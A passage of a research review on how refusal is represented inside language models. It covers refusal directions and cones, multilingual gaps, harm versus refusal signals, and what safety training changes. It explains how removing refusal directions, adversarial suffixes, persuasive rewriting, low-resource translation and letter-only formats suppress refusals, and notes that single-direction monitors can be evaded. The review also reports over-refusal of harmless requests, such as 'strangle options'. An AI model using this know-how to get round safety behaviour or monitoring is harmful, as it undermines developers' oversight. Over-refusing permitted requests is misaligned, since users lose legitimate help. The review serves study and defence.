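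An optimiser can search directly for a vector that controls refusal. It starts from a random vector and keeps the model's weights fixed. One penalty grows when the model fails to answer a harmful request with the vector removed from its hidden states. A second grows when the model fails to refuse a harmless request with the vector added. A third measures how far removing the vector shifts the model's token probabilities on harmless requests, using the KL divergence. The optimiser adjusts the vector to reduce the total penalty, which fits a single direction to all the prompts.

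The third penalty is the main improvement over taking averages. A difference in means includes whatever separates the two sets of prompts, and a researcher can only choose the least disruptive candidate. With the penalty, the optimiser can adjust the vector to avoid anything that harmless replies depend on.

Across seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing the optimised direction suppressed refusal about as well as removing the difference in means. Subtracting a fixed amount of it worked better on average, and adding it to harmless prompts induced more refusals. It also did less damage on TruthfulQA:

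| Model | No change | Difference in means removed | Optimised direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The optimised direction avoided 40% of the drop in TruthfulQA performance on average, with a range from 10% in Qwen2.5 3B to 61% in Qwen2.5 14B. So at least part of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw probably came from estimating the direction imprecisely. The rest may come from the overlap between TruthfulQA and refusal, or from imprecision that the optimiser did not remove.

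The search is partly circular because Wollschläger and colleagues trained the vector to produce replies that they had generated by removing or adding the difference in means. Their optimiser could find new directions with the same effect, but it was unlikely to find a form of refusal that the difference in means doesn't influence. They list their use of these training targets among their limitations.

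### Cones of refusal directions

The same method can search for a whole region of directions. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for a set of perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

has the properties of a refusal direction. They call this region a concept cone. With two vectors it is a quarter of a plane, and with three it has the shape of a room's corner, extending outwards without limit. The λ values cannot be negative, because pushing backwards along one of the vectors would weaken refusal while the others strengthened it.

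Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. To measure how well a cone worked, they drew 256 directions from it at random and removed each one in turn. The weakest directions got worse as the researchers added dimensions, and in Gemma 2 2B performance fell markedly beyond four. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported more dimensions than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room, since a hidden state has 5,120 numbers in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. Five is the highest dimension at which they found usable cones, but the true dimension of refusal, if it has one, could differ between models.

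A cone contains infinitely many directions, so the direction found in 2024 cannot be unique, but the model may still have only one way of deciding to refuse. The toy score 0.6x + 0.8y − 2, for example, depends on the hidden state along only one direction. A harmful prompt at (3, 2) scores 1.4. Removing the x component leaves (0, 2) and a score of −0.4, while removing the y component leaves (3, 0) and a score of −0.2, so either removal makes the toy model comply. A harmless prompt at (1, 1) scores −0.6, and adding 3 along either axis raises this above zero, which makes the model refuse. The two axes are perpendicular, yet both pass both tests, as does every direction between them. The toy model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone even though its decision depends on a single direction.

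### When perpendicular directions interact

To show that refusal has several mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues needed evidence that the directions affect refusal independently. Perpendicular directions don't guarantee this, because later layers can reconnect them. If u and v are perpendicular, removing v leaves the component along u unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers compute new contributions from whatever remains, and these can change the component along u.

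Suppose a later layer adds max(0, x − 1) to y. The state (3, 2) becomes (3, 4). If a researcher removes the x component first, the state is (0, 2), the layer adds nothing, and y stays at 2. Removing x has halved the final value of y, although the two axes are perpendicular. Researchers found a similar effect in real models between the difference in means and a refusal direction perpendicular to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

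They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one doesn't change the hidden states' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. They added a penalty for such changes to the search and found a direction that barely affected the difference in means but still controlled refusal. They then searched for more directions, each independent of all the earlier ones.

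Each new direction was less effective than the one before, but several still did much better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together suppressed more refusals, and removing four or more suppressed more than removing the difference in means. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers didn't produce the same improvement, so deleting more of the hidden state does not by itself explain it. Changes to a prompt's text could also weaken one of the independent directions, so that direction varies among hidden states that real inputs can produce.

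Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms produce refusal. Their evidence for separate signals is good, but those signals could still contribute to a single decision. For example, one might respond to violence and another to illegality, and a later layer could add them up. Removing one would leave the others unchanged, and removing several would lower the total further, as the experiments found. Looking at requests that a model declines for different reasons helps distinguish several decisions from a single decision with several inputs.

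### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline many requests that involve no danger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals into 11 categories. Six concern safety, content policy or professional advice. Others cover requests that need abilities the model lacks, treat it as a person with a body, leave out necessary information or have no determinate answer. The last category is mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Joad and colleagues computed a difference in means for each category in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

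In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 (an angle of roughly 53° to 66°), and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals over missing information or missing abilities.

These similarities are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they look, because 10 of the 11 directions start from the same average of harmless prompts. If the averages for two other groups of prompts were as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three points would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions would then meet at 60°, giving a cosine of 0.5 without any shared refusal signal. The geometry supports the conclusion that the categories differ, but showing what they have in common requires other evidence.

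Joad and colleagues added refusal directions to the hidden states, one at a time, and tested the model on 200 prompts, half of which it should decline. They chose the prompts so that the unaltered model was wrong on half of each kind. In Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse 92–100% of the prompts it should decline and 93–100% of those it should answer. The directions behaved like a single control, increasing refusals of both kinds of prompt without making the model better at telling which to refuse.

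Much of this agreement comes from the strength of the intervention, because the directions have little room to differ once a model refuses nearly everything. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker settings and describe the same trade-off, although some of the categories unrelated to safety approached the maximum refusal rate more slowly. There were exceptions even at full strength. With the direction for incomplete requests, Qwen 7B refused only 50% of the prompts it should decline and 47% of those it should answer.

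The choice of direction affected the wording of the model's refusals more than their number. Directions from requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it is an AI. Directions from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion, and directions from safety datasets led to moral judgements or warnings about the law.

Results from removing directions are less consistent. Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left refusal rates of about 30–50% in categories unrelated to safety. Yet on a pooled test across categories, the same kind of removal reversed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma, 14.1% in Llama 3 8B and 12.5% in Qwen 7B. These low rates are hard to reconcile with a collapse of safety refusals, or with Arditi and colleagues' 79.2% success rate on HarmBench with the Qwen 7B chat model. Differences in prompts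 and judges may explain some of the gap.

A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories did far better on the pooled test, reversing 81.1% of refusals in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. Mixing the categories averages out what is specific to each and keeps what they share. The result suggests that the categories share a component, and that a direction taken from one category may capture it poorly.

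Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the component consists of. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. People can often interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. The researchers selected refusal features, which were active more often on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless ones it answered. A few of these features appeared in every category, and many more appeared in only one or a few. Adding the average of ten refusal features reproduced the control effect, while random features had much weaker effects.

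On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of an overlapping set of features, in which the core features trigger refusal and the tail features shape its style. What the features represent is less certain. Joad and colleagues used a language model to help label them, and several got a label about harm in one dataset and one about missing abilities in another.

### "I can't help with that" and "I don't know"

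Prompts that a model refuses for safety usually differ in subject and style from those it refuses for lack of knowledge, which makes the two kinds of refusal hard to compare. To control for this, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. A question about how to find a phone number, for example, can name someone who doesn't exist or a real person whose number is private. Two further versions make small edits so that the model can properly answer. The researchers kept only the sets on which all six of their models refused and answered as intended. Three were ordinary chat models, and three were copies that they had trained further to give both kinds of refusal.

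Each kind of refusal has its own harmless baseline here, so the equilateral-triangle problem does not arise. The two directions still had a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues split each direction into a shared part, along the line midway between the two, with a length of 0.92–0.95, and a remainder with a length of 0.32–0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine, so they add no evidence, but they show that two directions can be mostly alike and still differ noticeably.

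Linear probes trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. Probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is about 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on a signal shared by both kinds of refusal, and that knowledge refusals depend more on a separate assessment of whether the model can answer.

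The difference between the two directions became pronounced only in the last layers. The researchers multiplied the shared direction and the difference by the model's final matrix to see which words each made more likely. The shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference had words about availability, such as "presently", at one end and words such as "illegal" and "privacy" at the other. The researchers propose that a model commits to refusing first and specifies the grounds later.

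This would explain how several directions could have one behavioural effect, but the evidence for the order of events is indirect. The gap in the probes' accuracy already appeared in the early layers, so the model holds some information about the type of refusal well before the last layer. Adding the safety direction or the knowledge direction to the hidden states also raised refusal rates a lot in the specially trained Llama but only a little in the specially trained Gemma.

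Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added a third reason to decline, that the question is ambiguous. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers. Their prompts came in pairs that differed by one phrase. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that name, but adding "2006" makes it clear.

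The directions Itai and colleagues found were much less similar than those Son and colleagues found, which had a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79. The similarity was 0.19 between harm and missing knowledge, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. These values probably aren't accidental, since two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Itai and colleagues compared directions from slightly different layers, which may lower the figures. Their prompts also varied more across types, since the knowledge questions were mostly trivia and the harmful ones were instructions, whereas Son and colleagues matched the subject and wording across both types. The measured similarity between two kinds of refusal depends a great deal on how the researcher writes the prompts.

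Even so, changing one direction affected the others. Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction while the model answered a question about who played an invented film character. The model had previously reasoned that it did not recall the character, but after the change it named an actress who doesn't exist. Suppressing a model's safety refusals may therefore also make it more likely to fabricate answers. Subtracting the ambiguity direction, by contrast, made the model less likely to decline questions beyond its knowledge but barely changed its refusals of harmful requests.

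Itai and colleagues also compared their matched pairs with the usual method, used by Arditi and colleagues, of taking harmful and harmless prompts from unrelated datasets. Directions from the matched pairs had consistently stronger effects on all three kinds of refusal. Unrelated datasets differ in length, style and subject as well as harmfulness, and the difference in means includes all of these differences. The direction Arditi and colleagues found was probably a more precise direction mixed with some of these other differences, which fits the smaller TruthfulQA losses that Wollschläger and colleagues achieved by optimisation.

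### The same direction in other languages

In 2025 Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported that refusal directions transfer almost perfectly between languages. They translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages, and found that a direction from any language in which the model reliably refused also worked in the others. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) observes that only one of these languages, Yoruba, clearly lacked the digital text and tools that models learn from. She added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B.

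The unaltered model already failed to refuse most harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik. The table gives the share of harmful requests that it did not refuse, before and after removing a direction computed from each language:

| Language of the request | No change | English direction removed | Belarusian direction removed | Bashkir direction removed | Tajik direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
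| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | 93.2% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 43.9% | 71.9% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 89.5% | 72.2% | 88.6% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 84.6% | 92.0% |

A high figure in the lower rows can be misleading because the model refused so few requests to begin with. Ivanova therefore divides the increase in compliance by the largest increase possible. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%, which is 9.8 points out of a possible 12.1, or 81%. Removing the Tajik direction had no effect on compliance in Tajik. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir, although removing a refusal direction should raise it.

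Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with such weak safety behaviour do not reliably control refusal in any language. That is a little too strong for the Tajik direction, because removing it raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. The Tajik direction evidently contains some of the refusal signal, though much less than the English one.

The method may explain this result. A difference in means can capture refusal only if the model treats the two groups of prompts differently. When the model answers 92% of the harmful requests, the harmful average comes mostly from prompts it does not refuse. The harmful and harmless states were also much less clearly separated in Bashkir and Tajik than in English.

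The model can still refuse in Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Requests in these languages seem to activate the refusal mechanism too weakly, so their speakers have less protection than English speakers even when nobody has tampered with the model.

These results come from one model and from machine translations. Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Farsi, checked the translations and was least confident about the Bashkir ones. Her figures also count every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance. Nguyen and colleagues' work on translated requests showed how much this can overstate harmful help, so the high compliance rates in Bashkir and Tajik mean that the model rarely refused in those languages, but its answers may not have been useful.

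### What is left of the single-direction claim

"Refusal is one direction" can mean that changing one direction is enough to control refusal, or that refusal consists of only one thing inside the model. Evidence for the first claim remains strong in open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, when requests are in a language that safety training covered well. Removing one suitable direction then suppresses most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it induces refusals. However, a safety-focused system prompt can restore much of Llama 2's resistance to harmful requests, and changing a poorly chosen direction may have little effect.

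Refusal involves more than one direction in the hidden states. Many directions pass the original tests, some of them barely influence one another, and refusals for different reasons produce different patterns there. The single direction from 2024 is best understood as one effective way to control a more complicated system.

Several signals, for harm, missing knowledge and perhaps other reasons to decline, may converge on a common decision to refuse, with the explanation added separately. This compromise fits most of the results, and the shared features that Joad and colleagues found and the strong alignment that Son and colleagues found in matched prompts both support it. But none of these experiments traces the signals to a point where they converge, and the low similarities that Itai and colleagues measured suggest that the shared part may be small in some models or for some prompts.

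Someone who wants to disable refusals needs only one effective direction, so the number of directions matters mainly to developers. A monitor that tracks a single direction could miss a refusal that fails along another, and training that protects only one direction may leave the rest of the cone vulnerable.

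## Does a model still recognise harm when it fails to refuse?

If a signal for harm feeds into a separate decision to refuse, a jailbreak could disrupt either one. Recognition fails when the jailbreak disguises a harmful request so well that the model's hidden states no longer distinguish it from a harmless one. If the hidden states still distinguish it but the model doesn't refuse as it usually would, the failure is in execution. "Recognition" here means only that harmful requests produce distinguishable hidden states, not that the model understands harm as a person would.

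A jailbreak can weaken a model's recognition of harm, or leave that recognition intact and weaken its effect on refusal. The reply looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires white-box access. Suppose a toy model multiplies its harm signal by 0.5 to get a refusal signal, and refuses when the refusal signal is above 1.5. An ordinary harmful request produces a harm signal of 4 and a refusal signal of 2, so the model refuses. One jailbreak lowers the harm signal to 1, which reduces the refusal signal to 0.5. Another keeps the harm signal at 4 but lowers the multiplier to 0.1, which reduces the refusal signal to 0.4. Both refusal signals are below 1.5, so the model doesn't refuse in either case.

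These two jailbreaks look almost the same to a researcher who measures only the refusal signal. Measuring the harm signal distinguishes them. So does raising the harm signal back to 4, which restores refusal after the jailbreak that lowered it but changes nothing after the other, where it never fell. A jailbreak could also weaken both the harm signal and the multiplier, so real cases may not fit either hypothesis neatly.

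### Two signals at two places in the prompt

On ordinary prompts, harmfulness and refusal usually occur together, so a probe for one may be detecting the other. To separate them, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmless instructions that a model refuses and harmful ones that it accepts. They examined the hidden states of three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2) at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token, just before the reply begins.

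At the last instruction token, the exceptions tended to group with other prompts of the same harmfulness. At the last template token, they grouped with other prompts that got the same response. The researchers therefore defined a harm score at the instruction token:

harm score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful centre) − cos(h, harmless centre)]

Each centre is the average hidden state of a group of instructions, and cos is cosine similarity. A positive score means the hidden state points more towards the harmful group. The refusal score is calculated the same way, but uses the last template token and the centres of refused and accepted instructions.

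Harmless instructions that Llama 2 refused had negative harm scores, meaning that its hidden states represented them as harmless. Something other than harm can therefore trigger a refusal. This supports Röttger and colleagues' suspicion, based only on models' replies, that particular words trigger over-refusal. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy.

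To test what the signals do, Zhao and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at each position and added it to the hidden states of harmless instructions. At the best layer for each, the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but dissimilar directions can still have the same role, as the refusal cones showed.

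The researchers therefore needed a task in which more harm and more refusal would lead to different answers. They followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful instruction now calls for an agreeable word, and a harmless one for a word that resembles a refusal. Qwen2 responded as follows:

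| Instruction | Usual answer | Change to the hidden states | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Harmfulness direction added | Moves towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Refusal direction added | Generally stays "No" |
| Harmless | No | Refusal direction subtracted | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Harmfulness direction subtracted | Moves to "No" |
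| Harmful | Certainly | Refusal direction subtracted | Stays "Certainly" |

In the third row, with less of the refusal direction, the model tended to answer that a harmless request could cause harm. This makes sense if the direction affects the choice between agreeable and negative words more than any assessment of the request. Adding the harmfulness direction and adding the refusal direction shift the answer in opposite ways, so they cannot be the same signal. Zhao and colleagues found similar results in the other models and with other wordings.

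The test depends on "No" being both an answer and a typical way to start a refusal. A reader of the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* asked what would happen if the model weren't told which words to answer with. The reply was that results could be mixed, since the steered model might decline to answer at all or might still answer something like "No". The experiment is good evidence that the harmfulness and refusal signals differ, but weaker evidence about the full effect of the refusal direction.

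Harmfulness directions also varied more between categories of harm than refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while refusal directions were nearly the same across categories. One would expect this if several signals for harm feed into a common refusal.

### What jailbreaks do to each signal

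Zhao and colleagues then turned the harm score into a detector, which they call Latent Guard. It labels a prompt harmful if its score is positive. Its accuracy on harmful prompts that a model had answered gives the share that the hidden states still placed on the harmful side:

| Model | Adversarial suffix | Ready-made template | Persuasive rewriting | Accepted without a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
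| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% | 54.6% |

An adversarial suffix is a string, often meaningless to people, that an optimiser finds and an attacker appends to a request. A template wraps the request in a prepared scenario, and persuasive rewriting presents it as something reasonable. With suffixes, the harm score stayed positive in nearly every case, which suggests that the models recognised the harm but failed to refuse. With templates, the score stayed positive in nearly every case for both Llama models, but in only about half for Qwen2.

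Persuasion fits the recognition hypothesis better, at least in Llama 2, where most of the successful prompts had negative harm scores. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 classified even fewer of the persuasive prompts as harmful (between 0% and 17.8%). Rewriting may have made some of the prompts milder as well as more convincing, in which case their low harm scores would be partly accurate.

A detector that labelled every prompt harmful would score 100% throughout this table, so Latent Guard's accuracy on harmless prompts matters too. It correctly classified 78.5–100% of the harmless instructions that the models had refused. But a positive score can still be much lower than usual. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the detector can fail on prompts unlike those used to build it.

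They also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful instructions, but the harm score hardly changed. They report that the refusal representation also changed little. If neither signal changed much, this kind of fine-tuning probably altered how later computation uses them. This failure of execution would occur further downstream than the one suffixes cause.

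### How a suffix suppresses the refusal signal

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so appending a suffix to a request doesn't change the hidden states at the request's own tokens, or any harm signal in them. The suffix can affect only what the model computes at later tokens, including how much information from the request reaches them.

Arditi and colleagues tested this in Qwen 1.8B with one adversarial suffix and 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. They ran each instruction alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, then compared the hidden state at the last token with the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the instructions alone and with random suffixes, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

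To see why, the researchers looked at attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. A head at the last token divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens available to it and passes on information from each in proportion. The researchers projected each head's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. These heads normally attended to the instruction, but with the adversarial suffix added, they attended mostly to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply.

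Earlier work by Andy Zou and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues contrast their own result with this finding, but the two are compatible if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. The request remains recognisable as harmful at its own tokens, while the attention heads that would trigger a refusal take their information from other tokens. However, the evidence for this mechanism comes from one small model and one suffix, and Arditi and colleagues did not test whether redirecting the heads' attention to the request restored refusal.

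### When the request is in another language

Ivanova's results in Bashkir and Tajik suggested that requests in some languages activate refusal too weakly. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) asked whether models in such cases fail to recognise harm, or recognise it but fail to refuse. They translated 385 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one of similar structure, into 17 other languages and tested versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

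Llama failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in languages with abundant training data, such as Spanish and Chinese, but nearly 80% in the group of languages with the least. In that last group, Qwen failed to refuse about 55% and Aya about 35%. Like Ivanova's figures, these count every reply that isn't a refusal, even if it is useless.

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for harmfulness in each language and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Outside the lowest-resource group, the AUC was at least 0.85, even for languages such as Swahili in which the model often failed to refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, it approached 0.5 in the later layers. Recognition of harm therefore seems to persist in mid-resource languages but break down in the lowest-resource ones.

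Ifebi and colleagues treat refusal as a threshold, so the model refuses if its hidden state lies far enough along the refusal direction. In many languages a harm signal exists but points too far away from that direction to move the hidden state past the threshold. When they classified failures layer by layer, most were mixed, with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weak. They found no case in which a strong harm signal reached the refusal mechanism and the model still failed to refuse.

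This account is less secure than the probe scores suggest. The researchers trained the probes on hidden states at the last template token, where Zhao and colleagues found that the model encodes refusal rather than harmfulness. A probe trained for one language may also detect a distinction that the model never uses. If a stronger harm signal led to a stronger refusal signal, the two should be positively correlated across languages. They were in Qwen (r = 0.53), but the correlation was negative in Llama (r = −0.68) and Aya (r = −0.79).

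### Restoring refusal on a single prompt

Averages over many prompts can hide exceptions. Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks, which doesn't explain the other 10%. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, therefore try to explain jailbreaks one at a time. Their method, LOCA, starts with a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It then searches for a small set of internal changes that makes the model refuse the jailbreak version too.

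LOCA uses activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. The original request and the jailbreak usually differ in length, so LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the original request until each token of the jailbreak is matched to one. It also copies only one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time, so a person can try to interpret each change.

Testing every feature at every token would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effects with a gradient. Its score is the KL divergence between the model's first-token probabilities on the two prompts, which measures how far the jailbreak has moved the model from its original refusal. For a feature direction v,

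predicted change in score = (g · v) × ((h_original − h_jailbreak) · v)

Here g is the gradient of the score with respect to the jailbreak's hidden state at that token. If moving one unit along v lowers the score by 0.3, and the original prompt lies 2 units further along v, the predicted change in the score is −0.6. LOCA makes the change with the largest predicted reduction, then recomputes the gradient, because one change can alter the effect of the next, and repeats.

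In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of six changes restored refusal. Two earlier methods, which rank all their changes at once and apply each one to every token, generally failed even after 20 changes. In the early layers, the most important changes were at the tokens of the user's request. In the later layers, almost all of LOCA's changes were at punctuation and template tokens. This agrees with the positions Zhao and colleagues identified, and suggests that information about the request gathers at the end of the prompt as it passes through the layers.

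Six changes are enough to restore a refusal, but they aren't necessarily what the jailbreak disrupted. Copying features from the original request puts some of that request back, which might restore refusal whatever caused the failure. LOCA also picks the best change at each step, so a smaller combination might exist. The method is most useful for comparing jailbreaks, because if some stop the model from recognising harm and others stop it from acting on that recognition, the changes that repair them should differ.

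### Answering with a letter

Models can also fail to refuse when nobody is trying to jailbreak them. WMDP, whose biology questions Che and colleagues used to measure retained knowledge, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared these questions with open-ended versions without answer options. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions that Llama refused in most open-ended attempts. Both models were also about as accurate on the questions they would otherwise refuse as on the rest.

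The researchers used a tuned lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. For an open-ended question that Llama tended to refuse, the first word of a refusal became gradually more likely from about layer 11. For the multiple-choice version, the correct letter became likely between layers 15 and 18, and the probability of the refusal word stayed close to zero at every layer. Most of the effect came from the instruction to answer with only a letter. Adding this instruction to questions that Llama usually refused lowered the probability of the refusal word from about 50% to 5%.

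An instruction to answer with a letter is enough to explain why a model doesn't begin with "I", so the missing word alone is weak evidence. The refusal direction is more informative. At layer 11 in Llama, the hidden states' cosine similarity with this direction was 0.11–0.12 for open-ended questions that the model mostly refused, and about 0.035 for the same questions in multiple-choice form. The similarity was about 0.03 for harmless prompts and 0.34 for clearly harmful ones.

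Epifantsev and colleagues propose that selecting an answer competes with refusing. When they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 64%, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. However, the disabled heads are in roughly layers 24 to 31, and the refusal direction was already weak at layer 11. Heads in later layers can't have weakened it there, so competition explains at most part of the effect. Disabling heads also did not restore refusal in Qwen.

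The study didn't measure a separate harm signal, so it doesn't establish that the model recognised the questions as hazardous but failed to refuse them. It does show that changing the expected form of the answer can leave the refusal direction almost inactive, even when the hazardous content is the same. Accuracy on WMDP is therefore evidence of what a model knows, but little evidence of what it would refuse.

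### How early the decision is readable

In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) measured how tightly safe and unsafe prompts cluster into two groups in five models from the Gemma, Granite, Llama and Qwen families. The separation peaked at an intermediate layer, well before the final one, and then declined. The researchers suggest that later layers add information for other tasks, which dilutes the safety signal without erasing it.

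They then kept only the early layers of each model and trained a small classifier on their hidden states to predict whether the full model would refuse. The best classifiers had an F1 score above 80% with as little as 20% of the model. An F1 score is high only when most predicted refusals are real and the classifier catches most of the real refusals.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues conclude that safety training embeds a safety classifier in part of the model. Their result shows that the information needed to predict a refusal is often available early, but the refusal itself may not be determined yet. On ordinary prompts, anything that reveals harmfulness also predicts refusal, so the small classifier could be detecting only that the model recognises harm. The separate refusal signal that Zhao and colleagues found became strong only in the later layers of Llama 2, although it appeared early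 in other models. Both results would fit a process in which a harm signal appears early and refusal is determined later, which would allow a jailbreak to intervene between the two steps.

### Where the refusal direction tracks behaviour poorly

Most of these arguments depend on the refusal direction being a good measure of whether a model is heading towards refusal. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as they replied to three kinds of jailbreak. At each token, they subtracted the average score of words typical of refusal from the average score of words typical of compliance. If the refusal direction tracks behaviour, this margin should fall as the hidden state moves along that direction.

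In Llama 3.1, the correlation over the first few tokens was strong for all three kinds of jailbreak (at least 0.70 in absolute value). It was moderate in Mistral and Gemma, reaching at most 0.46 and 0.50. In Qwen2.5, it had the wrong sign for two of the three kinds and averaged close to zero. Park and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to their fixed list of English words, which may not suit Qwen well. Their explanation is plausible, since other researchers have controlled refusal in Qwen models by changing a single direction. But it means that a measurement that works in Llama can give misleading results in another model.

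In Llama, changes in the word scores usually came one token before the matching changes in the refusal direction. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input, so during a reply the direction may partly reflect what the model has just written. These correlations don't establish which causes which.

A model can also begin to refuse after it has started its reply. In 40.0% of failed jailbreaks and 7.7% of successful ones, the model favoured compliance just before it started to write but favoured refusal on average over the reply. Most of the studies above rely on measurements at the end of the prompt, which would miss whatever caused this change.

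### Which explanation fits which failure

| Type of failure | What happens to the harm signal | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | Stays on the harmful side in 91–100% of successes | Execution |
| Ready-made template | Intact in two Llama models, but only about half the time in Qwen2 | Execution in Llama, unclear in Qwen2 |
| Persuasive rewriting | Lost in 25–58% of successes | Recognition in many cases |
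| Translation into a mid-resource language | Readable, but poorly aligned with the refusal direction | Mostly execution, with a weaker harm signal |
| Translation into a very low-resource language | Close to unreadable in later layers for some languages | Recognition |
| Multiple-choice format | Not measured | Execution is plausible but untested |

The evidence that a model recognises harm but fails to refuse is strongest for adversarial suffixes. The structure of a transformer guarantees that a suffix cannot change the hidden states of the request before it, and separate experiments found that the harm signal stayed intact while the refusal signal was suppressed. For persuasion and translation, whether the model still recognises harm varies with the prompt, model or language. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

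If a jailbroken model still recognises that a request is harmful, developers can catch the request with a monitor that reads the harm signal in the model's hidden states. If the model fails to recognise the harm, the monitor misses it too, and developers have to improve the model's representation of harm or rely on a check outside the model.

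## What does safety training change inside a model?

Most of the experiments so far examine how refusals work in a finished chat model, so they can't show how much of the mechanism comes from safety training and how much the model already had after pretraining. To find out, researchers compare a model before and after safety training, or train several copies of it in different ways.

Four studies from 2024 shaped this line of work. Their models are old by now, but the idea they left behind, that safety training is shallow, still guides research. Papers use the word in at least three senses:

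| Shallow in | Meaning | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
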